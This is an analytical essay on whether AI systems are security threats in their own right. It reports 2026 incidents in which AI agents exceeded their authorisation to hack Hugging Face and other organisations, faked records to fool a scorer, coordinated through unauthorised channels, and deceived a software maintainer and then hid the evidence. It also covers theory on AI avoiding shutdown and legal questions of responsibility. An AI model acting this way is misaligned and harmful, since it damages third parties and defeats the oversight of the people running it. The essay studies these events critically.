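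These proposals are good whether or not AI systems are dangerous in their own right. Her account of the cause is less well supported. She concludes that the models "escaped because someone left the door open", but an open door explains an escape only if something inside is able and inclined to leave. A rifle left in an unlocked room stays there until somebody picks it up. In August, OpenAI confirmed that safeguards had been reduced, which partly supports her. But it also reported that the models got around controls designed to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure.

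Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour without fully controlling it. The law has long recognised this kind of responsibility. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper took every reasonable care, and courts don't have to classify the tiger as a tool to reach that result. If anything, a company bears more responsibility for running its systems unattended when it knows they may act against instructions.

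The disagreement about causes still matters for Klonick's case against the kill switch. If properly built containment would hold the models, then audits and liability are probably enough, and an emergency power to shut systems down adds cost and some risk of abuse. If a capable model might escape even sound containment, a government would want both the audits and the switch.

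## What is the evidence that AI systems are dangers in their own right?

The evidence is an argument that is nearly 20 years old and a handful of incidents in 2026. The argument is that training can give a system goals its developers did not want, and that many such goals would lead it to gain more access and avoid correction. In the incidents, AI agents acted against real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The incidents support some steps of the argument much better than others.

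### Unwanted goals

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it, so it may score well for reasons they did not intend. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong behaviour. About ten years ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In other cases the score is right but the system still learns a different goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described rewarding a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same points in training, so the score did not distinguish between the two goals.

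Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that capable systems with very different goals, including unwanted ones, would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better if they had more computing power and wider access, and if nobody switched them off or changed their goals. Either could seek these things without any ill will towards people.

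Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim in 2021 for idealised agents that always choose the best available course. To see why it holds, suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, there is a nine in ten chance that the top one requires staying on.

Theorists can show on paper that keeping access would help a system achieve many possible goals, but not that any particular model has such a goal. Developers train models to accept correction rather than picking their goals at random, so a well-trained model could be an exception. It is an empirical question whether training produces unwanted goals, whether real systems pursue them through long plans, and whether they then evade the people in charge. Before 2026, most of the evidence came from games,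 staged experiments and coding assistants that cheated at their tasks.

### Two warnings from the defence establishment

Some American defence researchers took up the argument before the incidents. In March 2025 one of them, Jim Mitre of RAND, described to a Senate subcommittee five AGI security problems, which James Fearon has also assessed. Four of the problems in Mitre's testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), come from what people do with AGI or do to get it: wonder weapons, a shift in the balance of power, a "malicious mentor" for amateur weapon-makers, and an unstable race.

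Only the fourth item on Mitre's list, artificial entities with agency, drops the tool framing, and Fearon set that one aside. Mitre told the senators that AGI might become an "independent actor on the global stage". He gave the example of a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its confinement and acts across the internet. His test is whether a system behaves with enough autonomy and agency to count as an actor, so a government could apply it without deciding whether the system really wants anything. He advised officials to plan for a loss of control and for China getting ahead, but did not estimate how likely either was.

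Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, went further that November in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They argue that a powerful AI outside human control could threaten the United States on the scale of a hostile state. They call such an AI a "novel class of threat actor" and say security doctrine overlooks it because defence planners think about human adversaries, state or non-state. It might have unfamiliar motives and be impossible to deter.

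As evidence, the paper cites separate abilities that researchers had measured in models, including the ability to deceive overseers, persuade people and copy themselves to other computers. The threat depends on someone or something combining these abilities at a much larger scale, which had not happened. Rogue AI takes up only two paragraphs of the paper, which is mostly about rival governments and small groups. The paper departs from the usual framing by treating AI itself as a danger, but it still frames that danger as a threat to the United States.

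### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was meant to work alone, using one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Those agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

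The best account of why the agents did it is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

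Many of the agents had exercises that could not be solved with the specified flaw. They soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they had read the published description of the test and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag without using that flaw. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how this scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive.

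The agents anticipated a scorer that would check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had.

METR read the transcripts in August and found that agents had often written that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". This partly contradicts early reports, which suggested that the agents hardly understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in July that the models were not explicitly hacking Hugging Face and were just completing a task. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using credentials it had no right to. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four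 hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

The agents also organised themselves. One sent out about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Others invented mailboxes, a system of holds and vetoes, and digital signatures, which they added after a case of mistaken identity. These arrangements did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

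These findings only partly fit the argument from unwanted goals. The agents gathered access and credentials with no clear use for them, much as Omohundro would have predicted. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, though all of those that METR found were small tests. But in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was to fool the automated scorer, not to escape human supervision. Because the results would help other agents, many also agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, which is odd behavior for a system that wants to stay on. A defender could answer that the theory predicts loyalty to a goal, not to one copy of a program, and that losing one agent does little harm to a goal that hundreds share.

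### Anthropic's and Britain's cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three break-ins at outside organisations. It told the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

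The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Three break-ins amount to about one per 47,000 runs, but this rate doesn't show how often Claude would break in if it could, since most runs may have offered no way out of the test environment. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model were each responsible for one incident, the earliest in April. Claude was looking for hidden information in an exercise when it came across real systems and mistook them for part of the exercise.

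The third case came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so no agent had to escape containment. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the volunteer maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

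Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The gap between 21 and 3 per cent may reflect a difference in how the two models tend to behave. But most of the actions came from the sustained effort of one agent, which left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The nine runs were therefore not independent of one another, and AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

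### Faulty tests, or conduct that nobody intended?

These incidents can be read as badly designed tests of a tool. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in its test, and OpenAI found that those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the agents' message board. OpenAI had also lowered its safeguards, which Klonick criticises. One of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who handled the later security alert did not learn how significant this was. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. AISI had set up some runs so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that nobody had told AISI's agents what they must not do online. It also reports that some commentators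 wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts, though that suspicion makes little sense for AISI, a government body with no model to sell.

On the other reading, the tests only gave the agents an opportunity to act on tendencies they already had. The message boards began in May, during training and well before the July exercises. OpenAI found that agents probed its infrastructure more often as one training run went on, and that training then rewarded the probing. It also thinks that agents learned to contact one another partly because it had trained them to work in teams. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In AISI's tests, some agents targeted real people even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

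Both readings can be true, because the first mostly explains why the incidents happened when they did and the second explains what the agents did once they were stuck. Better tests would have prevented most of the harm in July, but they would not have changed what the models were inclined to do, and ordinary customers also give agents impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's guardrails may well catch such behaviour in its products, but that would not be a reason to trust the agents themselves.

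Anthropic's case fits the first reading best, since a system that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise has made the kind of error that accident theory already covers. The Hugging Face attack is much harder to describe that way, because the agents wrote that they were out of bounds and carried on. OpenAI itself called what they did "dangerous actions that no human directed".

### Four criteria

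Four questions help to separate a malfunctioning tool from an independent source of danger. Did the system pursue an aim that no user had set? Did it persist after someone corrected it? Did it coordinate with other systems? How much harm did it do? In the table, 0 means no, 1 means partly and 2 means clearly. For harm, 1 is a break-in with no reported lasting damage and 2 is loss of life or something comparable. The table includes the Patriot missile's two mistaken shootdowns in 2003 for comparison.

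| Case | Aim no user set | Persistence after correction | Coordination | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | 0 | No test of it | 0 | 1 |
| AISI's runs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patriot, 2003 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Hugging Face agents get a 2 for their aim because they worked to defeat a condition set by their instructions. OpenAI also found that some stopped reasoning about their own task and pursued whatever might help the group. A sceptic could lower the rating to 1, arguing that the agents were still seeking the passing score OpenAI had asked for.

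The agents' 1 for persistence is a compromise. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, which wiped the agents' first message board, and within days agents had built another. These were new agents that rediscovered the method rather than old ones that had waited out the repair. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, some reported that it no longer worked. Others turned to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. AISI's agent gets a 1 because it hid evidence of its actions after a person objected, although its operators had not yet tried to stop it. When they did, they ended every run within an hour of the alert.

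AISI's case shows that the first criterion may be too strict. Its agents used deception that nobody had asked for while trying to solve the exercise they had been set. This still counts against the tool framing, because no user's intent explains the deception. The October 2026 American definition of a "control incident" is consistent with this, since it doesn't refer to the system's aims.

A high score for independence does not mean greater danger, as the Patriot's row shows. The Patriot killed three people without any aim of its own, while the 2026 incidents are not known to have killed anybody.

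### Can anyone read a machine's motives?

Most of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from reasoning that the agents wrote down, and models do not always write down what influenced them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do so more or less often. An agent that writes about helping "peers" and "the collective" may be reporting the reason for its next step, or it may be imitating what usually comes after the discovery of a swarm in the fiction it was trained on.

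The talk of sacrifice is especially suspect. Before agreeing to end its run early for the others, one agent noted, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." It had seen its flag by an illegitimate route and expected to fail anyway, so it gave up little by ending its run. An agent that gave up a task it expected to pass would be stronger evidence of concern for other agents.

METR acknowledges a second problem, its reliance on AI for the analysis. Three people could not read all the material, so they gave most of the analysis to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the attackers used. The assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying. One did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR could not rule out that the assistants had lied. The assistants also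 classified the motives in the sample of 100 agents, and the investigators did not have time to check those classifications in detail. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is better supported, because people read many of the passages, but METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time for it.

The transcripts are also a selected sample. OpenAI chose them by searching for agents that had used the message board, so they provide little evidence about the tens of thousands of agents it launched. If there were at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent ever joined the board. OpenAI's finding that misbehaviour rose during training has a similar weakness, because it came from monitors that the company had tuned with hindsight to recognise this kind of incident. OpenAI also set the dates that METR could examine and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment and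 stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgment calls.

AISI has a different difficulty because it does not know when its agent believed it was dealing with real people. The maintainer would have received the same messages whether the agent knew he was real and was deceiving him, or thought he was a character in an exercise and was playing a game badly.

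These doubts weaken any forecast considerably more than they weaken the claim that nobody planned the agents' conduct. That claim rests mainly on what OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had asked for and what the systems then did. If the Hugging Face agents were only trying to pass a test, similar attacks should become rare once developers stop setting impossible tests and rewarding cheating. If training gave them a broader habit of collecting access and helping one another, that habit could also appear where there is no test to pass, such as in a hospital's scheduling system or a bank.

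## What happens when officials face an attack with no state behind it?

Officials often have to respond to a cyberattack before they know who launched it. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise on what they might do if the culprit turned out to be uncontrolled AI agents. The players found that a good response to one suspect would be a bad response to another. Officials face a similar difficulty under international law, because most of its remedies depend on linking the attack to a state.

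### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Joel Predd, a co-author, had earlier drawn up the list of five AGI security problems with Jim Mitre.

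In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

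The four groups had 50 members. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The officials came from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. All 11 members of the fourth group had worked in government, while the third group's 12 members included one official and nine junior analysts.

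In the first turn of every run, the players argued about who was responsible. Their suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent, but Smith and colleagues do not report whom the players suspected first or how many favoured each. The report's heading for this discussion is a question about China's involvement and mentions no other suspect, which suggests that China was prominent.

The players' preferred response depended on the suspect. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise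 against China in the Taiwan Strait while seeking its close cooperation. The players were also more inclined towards aggressive measures when they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the cyber defences of military systems and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

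They found that the government lacked much of what it would need. It had no good way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and it would depend on the companies that made them, some of them foreign. The players wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, find out who owned it, and tell an accident from an intentional attack. Since most AI experts work for private companies, this might require a partnership with the laboratories. Events bore this out in July 2026, when Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events without identifying the model that had attacked it, until OpenAI came forward, according to Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*

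Once the players learned that a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, and a back channel to China. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet links that any joint response would need. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. The United States and China have since announced an incident channel, which could become part of the back channel the players wanted.

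Four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise are too few to show how often officials would choose a given response, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. By comparison, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND exercise on an AI-generated virus with ten runs and 119 participants. Robot Insurgency's designers decided that AI agents were guilty, so the game provides no evidence that such an attack is likely. It also had no comparison group, such as one that received the same first reports without a rogue AI among the suspects.

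The demand for faster attribution is partly due to the game's design, since players who aren't told the culprit will naturally ask who did it. The finding that the responses are incompatible is better supported, because it doesn't depend on which suspect the designers chose. A Canadian workshop in March 2025 avoided the attribution problem by telling about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives what kind of AI each scenario involved. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists international cooperation to prevent anyone from developing an uncontrollable superintelligence as the possible response to the workshop's scenario about such a system. That is sensible advice, but it would come too late for the players in RAND's second turn.

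### Leaving AI off the list

The players in the exercise could at least consider a rogue AI from the start. An official who rules it out completely cannot correct the mistake by collecting more evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why. If some evidence is 50 times likelier when AI agents are responsible than when anyone else is, then

Probability of AI after the evidence = (prior × 50) ÷ (prior × 50 + 1 − prior)

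The prior is the probability of the AI hypothesis before the evidence arrives. Suppose investigators find that the attack damaged Chinese and American systems equally and that nobody has made a demand. If this evidence is 50 times more likely under the AI hypothesis, a prior of 0.02 gives 1 ÷ 1.98, or about 0.51. A prior of zero gives zero, however strong the evidence is. Singer's threat formula has the same weakness when an analyst enters zero for an AI system's intent.

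An official who rules out AI assigns its share of the probability to the other suspects. In the table, two officials see the same evidence, which fits China and terrorists equally badly. Both initially consider China two and a half times as likely as terrorists to be responsible, but only the first official considers AI a possible attacker.

| Suspect | First official, before | First official, after | Second official, before and after |
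|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Terrorists | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| AI agents | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0 |

If the government retaliates whenever it is at least 60 per cent sure who attacked, the second official will recommend retaliating against China and the first will not. More evidence can also make the error larger. If the findings fit China badly but fit terrorists only a fifth as well, the second official becomes 93 per cent sure of China.

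A very low prior does much less harm than a prior of zero. An official who starts at 0.001 would reach about 5 per cent after the first piece of evidence and about 71 per cent after a second, independent piece of the same strength. In 2024 a prior that low might have been reasonable. Few analysts would say outright that the chance is zero, but an agency can produce the same result with a reporting form that lists only states, criminals and terrorists.

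Officials could also make the opposite mistake and blame a runaway AI for an attack that a state had disguised as one. If such disguises were common enough that the evidence was only five times more likely if a runaway AI was responsible than if it wasn't, a prior probability of 2 per cent would rise to only about 9 per cent. Investigators would then need evidence that is harder to fake, such as logs from the company that trained the model.

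### Which state is responsible?

Once an injured government has found the cause of an attack, it will want to know whom it can hold responsible. The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles do not address whether an AI system could itself be responsible. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* explains that they concern only states.

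The rules work best when a state runs the AI. Suppose an army uses an agent to defend its networks, and the agent breaks into a foreign ministry that it has mistaken for the source of an attack. Article 4 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its own organs, and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that the state is therefore responsible no matter what carried out the action. Article 7 supports that reading by analogy, since it holds a state responsible even for officials who disobey instructions. On this view, the state could not escape responsibility by proving that the agent had ignored orders.

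Lawyers disagree more about whether an unintended intrusion breaches an obligation. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) claim that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. This is too general, because Article 2 does not mention intent, and whether intent matters depends on the obligation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) treats the issue as open for sovereignty, and asks what would follow if a state's defensive AI interfered with another state without its operators' knowledge. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) emphasises causation and foreseeability instead. On that approach, a government that had already seen its AI agents exceed their limits would have a weaker excuse if they did so again.

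A state is usually not responsible for the actions of an AI that a company runs. Article 8 covers private conduct only when a state instructed, directed or controlled it. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the Contra rebels' violations, even though it had financed, organised and equipped them and helped to select their targets. By that standard, a Pentagon contract with an AI laboratory would not make the United States responsible for a break-in during the laboratory's tests. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that agents' actions are "not directly attributable to a state", which is right for a company's agent but too broad for one that an army runs.

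If nobody is running the agents, as in RAND's second turn, there may be no state conduct to attribute. In that case, the injured government would have no right to take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make a wrongdoer comply with the law, and a government may take them only against a state that has broken it.

### Self-defence without an attacker

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but does not specify who the attacker must be. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice treated the right as a response to an attack by one state on another. The United States and several allies take a broader view. In 2014 the United States justified air strikes against Islamic State in Syria partly by arguing that the Syrian government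 was unable or unwilling to stop the group's attacks. Many other governments reject that argument.

Even the broader view was designed for groups of people who intend to attack. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice noted that nobody had proved a mine that hit a US-flagged tanker was laid specifically to harm it or other US vessels. Governments also tend to treat accidents differently from deliberate attacks. When a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022, early reports blamed Russia, but NATO soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and nobody claimed a right to strike back. A government could argue that 26 deaths in Los Angeles amount to an armed attack whatever caused them, but it would have little precedent to cite.

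Even an attack with no state behind it would involve a state, because the servers running the agents would be on some state's territory. The United States could switch off a data centre in Virginia under its own laws, without claiming self-defence. But bombing servers in Malaysia would be a use of force against Malaysia, even if the agents running on them had carried out the attack. Malaysia's consent would remove that difficulty, which is a good reason to prepare diplomatic channels in advance, as RAND's players wanted to do.

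A less familiar rule, necessity, comes closer to treating AI as a danger in its own right. Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and the breach does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The peril does not have to be anyone's wrongful act. In 1967, for example, Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker outside its territorial waters, to burn off oil that threatened its coast. A government might use the same argument to justify remotely disabling hijacked servers abroad. Bombing them would be much harder to justify, because necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression.

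### The duty of the host state

States also have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice gave the classic statement of this duty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed sailors. Britain suspected that Yugoslavia had laid them at Albania's request, but the court did not find that proved and never established who had laid them. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships.

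This duty, which lawyers call due diligence, fits uncontrolled AI better than the other rules because it requires a host state but no state attacker. An article in Just Security argues that the duty covers harm from an agent's malfunction as well as from misuse, but says only that international law "arguably" imposes it on states where companies develop and deploy agents. Sceptics could answer that people lay mines, and that an agent acting by itself cannot violate another state's rights.

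The main difficulty is that states may not know about the attack. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until the victim disclosed it, so the US government could hardly have known sooner. If an injured state tells a host state which servers the agents are using, the host has to take reasonable steps to stop them, but it does not have to succeed. By the next morning the agents may have moved to a country that has not been warned or has few people able to find them.

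*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes a more demanding duty, which few governments have accepted. It argues that the potential existential risk from AI already obliges states to regulate the technology before any attack, and that after one they must investigate and prosecute the people responsible. It also argues that developers who go ahead knowing that they cannot predict a system's effects should bear more responsibility.

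Prosecutors would also struggle under domestic law because, as Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The main US statute covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI meant to access Hugging Face's computers. A victim could sue for negligence instead, but would have to prove what reasonable care requires when the developer holds most of the evidence.

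Treating an AI system like an employee would only partly solve this. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Similarly, a company would be liable for an agent that broke the law to complete its task, but probably not for one pursuing a goal of its own, so the victims of the most independent systems would have the weakest claims. Weil would rather hold companies liable on the same terms as the keepers of wild animals, though victims would still have to find out whose agent harmed them.

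## Can security theory treat AI systems as actors and keep the state?

A theory can treat an AI system as the source of a danger and still leave governments to deal with it. Several approaches do this, most of them older than modern AI. They differ on who can cause danger, whose security counts and what the remedy is, and each leaves something out.

### Terrorists after 2001

Security scholars have had to add a new kind of actor to their theories before. On 11 September 2001, 19 men from al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and no government had sent them. Robert Keohane's essay *The Globalization of Informal Violence, Theories of World Politics* argued that existing theories still supplied important parts of an explanation, but that scholars had to change some assumptions to combine those parts. They had thought about security in outdated geographical terms, and they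 now had to explain how groups without a state could use large-scale violence.

Much of the response to the September 11 attacks still targeted states. The United States attacked Afghanistan, whose Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, after officials claimed that Saddam Hussein's government had links to the group. The official commission on the attacks later found no evidence that the two had worked together on operations. Officials had added a non-state group to their list of threats, but they still looked for a state behind it. In the two-by-two table of actors and tools, terrorism moved the field down a row but left it in the tool column, because the hijackers controlled the airliners.

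Many people doubted that governments could deter attackers who were willing to die. A few years after the September 11 attacks, Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* that a government can threaten a group's political goals when threats to its members' lives are useless. Their example was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, which wanted self-government and had reason to avoid American hostility.

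An AI system may also have a goal that somebody can put at risk, but threatening that goal can give the system a reason to act against whoever enforces the threat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been reacting mainly to a scorer that they expected to penalise cheating. The case is a poor test of deterrence, though, because nobody had threatened to fail them for the attack itself.

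### Whose survival?

Terrorism changed who could attack, but governments still had to protect states and their people. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, had already loosened that assumption in 1998. They separated the referent object, the thing to be protected, from the "securitising actor", who declares that its survival is at stake and asks for emergency measures. An issue becomes a security issue when an audience accepts the declaration. The threat need not be an actor, since a rising sea can threaten an island. A scholar can therefore study uncontrolled AI in this framework without deciding whether it has aims.

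The framework explains how people come to treat something as a threat, but it is much less useful for judging how dangerous that thing is. It would describe a panic about a harmless chatbot and a justified alarm about an escaped system in much the same terms. Buzan and his co-authors also generally preferred ordinary politics to emergency measures, which cut debate short. They observed that nations and states make more effective referent objects than humanity does, partly because rivalry with other groups strengthens people's loyalty to their own.

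Nathan Sears argued in 2020 that humanity should be the referent object anyway. His framework of "existential security" covers human-made dangers that could end civilisation or the species. He warned that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. Suppose a safety measure would cost one country $50 billion and spare the world an expected loss of $500 billion, of which that country would bear 4 per cent. A government that counts everyone's losses will pay for the measure, but one that counts only national security will refuse, because the measure saves its own country only $20 billion.

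This answers Ashley's complaint that state-centrists see humanity's interests only as the sum of national interests. But no government acts for humanity, so the remedy still depends on the great powers agreeing. Sears also says more about whose survival is at stake than about how an AI system might come to threaten it.

### Moral agents and tools

By 2018 some analysts had noticed that AI might raise the question of what counts as an actor. The World Economic Forum's *How AI changes the way we need to think about international affairs* (2018) said that a non-human entity with agency could radically change how people understand politics, though it judged the AI of the time "somewhat mundane". Toni Erskine examined the question at length in 2024, beginning with the failings of her own discipline.

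Erskine thinks international relations theorists have always been careless about agency. They imagine a perfectly rational, independent individual, which no person is, and model states on it. They seldom defend the idea that a state can act. Alexander Wendt did, but even he worried about how far states resemble people. Theorists call states actors but have often treated international organisations as instruments, although the two have similar capacities. They say that states deliberate and choose, but rarely conclude that a state can be blamed for what it does.

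She therefore asks what makes something a moral agent, meaning an entity that can bear duties and blame, whether or not it behaves well. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its actions and their probable results, and act on its conclusions. Most adults can do this, though imperfectly. To qualify, an institution needs an identity beyond that of its members, a procedure that can commit it to decisions some of them oppose, the means to carry out those decisions, continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states and companies qualify, but the G7 and "coalitions of the willing" do not, so responsibility for their actions rests with their members.

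A synthetic moral agent would be a machine that met the same threshold. Erskine thinks none exists, because no machine has what she calls reflexive autonomy. The US Navy's Phalanx defence system can find, track and fire at a target by itself, but it can't examine its own code, reject it and act for its own reasons. She argues that until a machine can do this, its plans and preferences remain those of the people who built and operate it, and it is their tool. Even a synthetic moral agent would not be a "moral patient", a being to whom others owe concern for its own sake. States aren't moral patients either, although sanctions on a state may hurt the people in it, who are.

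Erskine's practical warning is that people may assign responsibility to machines that cannot bear it. She describes a test in which a mine-clearing robot, modelled on a stick insect, kept crawling after losing all but one of its legs, until a colonel stopped the exercise as inhumane. Soldiers who see suffering in a simple machine can also mistake a targeting system for something that takes responsibility. An operator may then feel less answerable for a shot, and a cabinet less answerable for a war that software recommended. Erskine wants designers to make a system's limits plain, avoid giving it human traits and remind users who decides. South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun does this last, perhaps by chance, when it warns intruders that "we" will shoot. Its operator has to enter a password before it can fire.

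Designers might later make a related mistake by assuming that a true synthetic moral agent would accept human duties. Erskine points out that it would feel no pain and have no place in human society. It would therefore lack some of the motives that restrain soldiers, such as sympathy for an enemy or the hope of being spared in return.

Erskine's division into moral agents and tools leaves no room for a system that is neither. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not bear blame in her sense. But it is hard to say that their preferences were those of OpenAI's engineers, because training can give a system preferences that its makers neither chose nor noticed, and the system can act on them without reflecting on them. Erskine's moral conclusion still holds, since OpenAI has to answer for the attack, but her explanation holds up less well because OpenAI's purposes don't explain what the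 agents did. She wrote before the 2026 incidents, and she set aside the fear of uncontrollable AI because she thought it distracted people from a more immediate danger.

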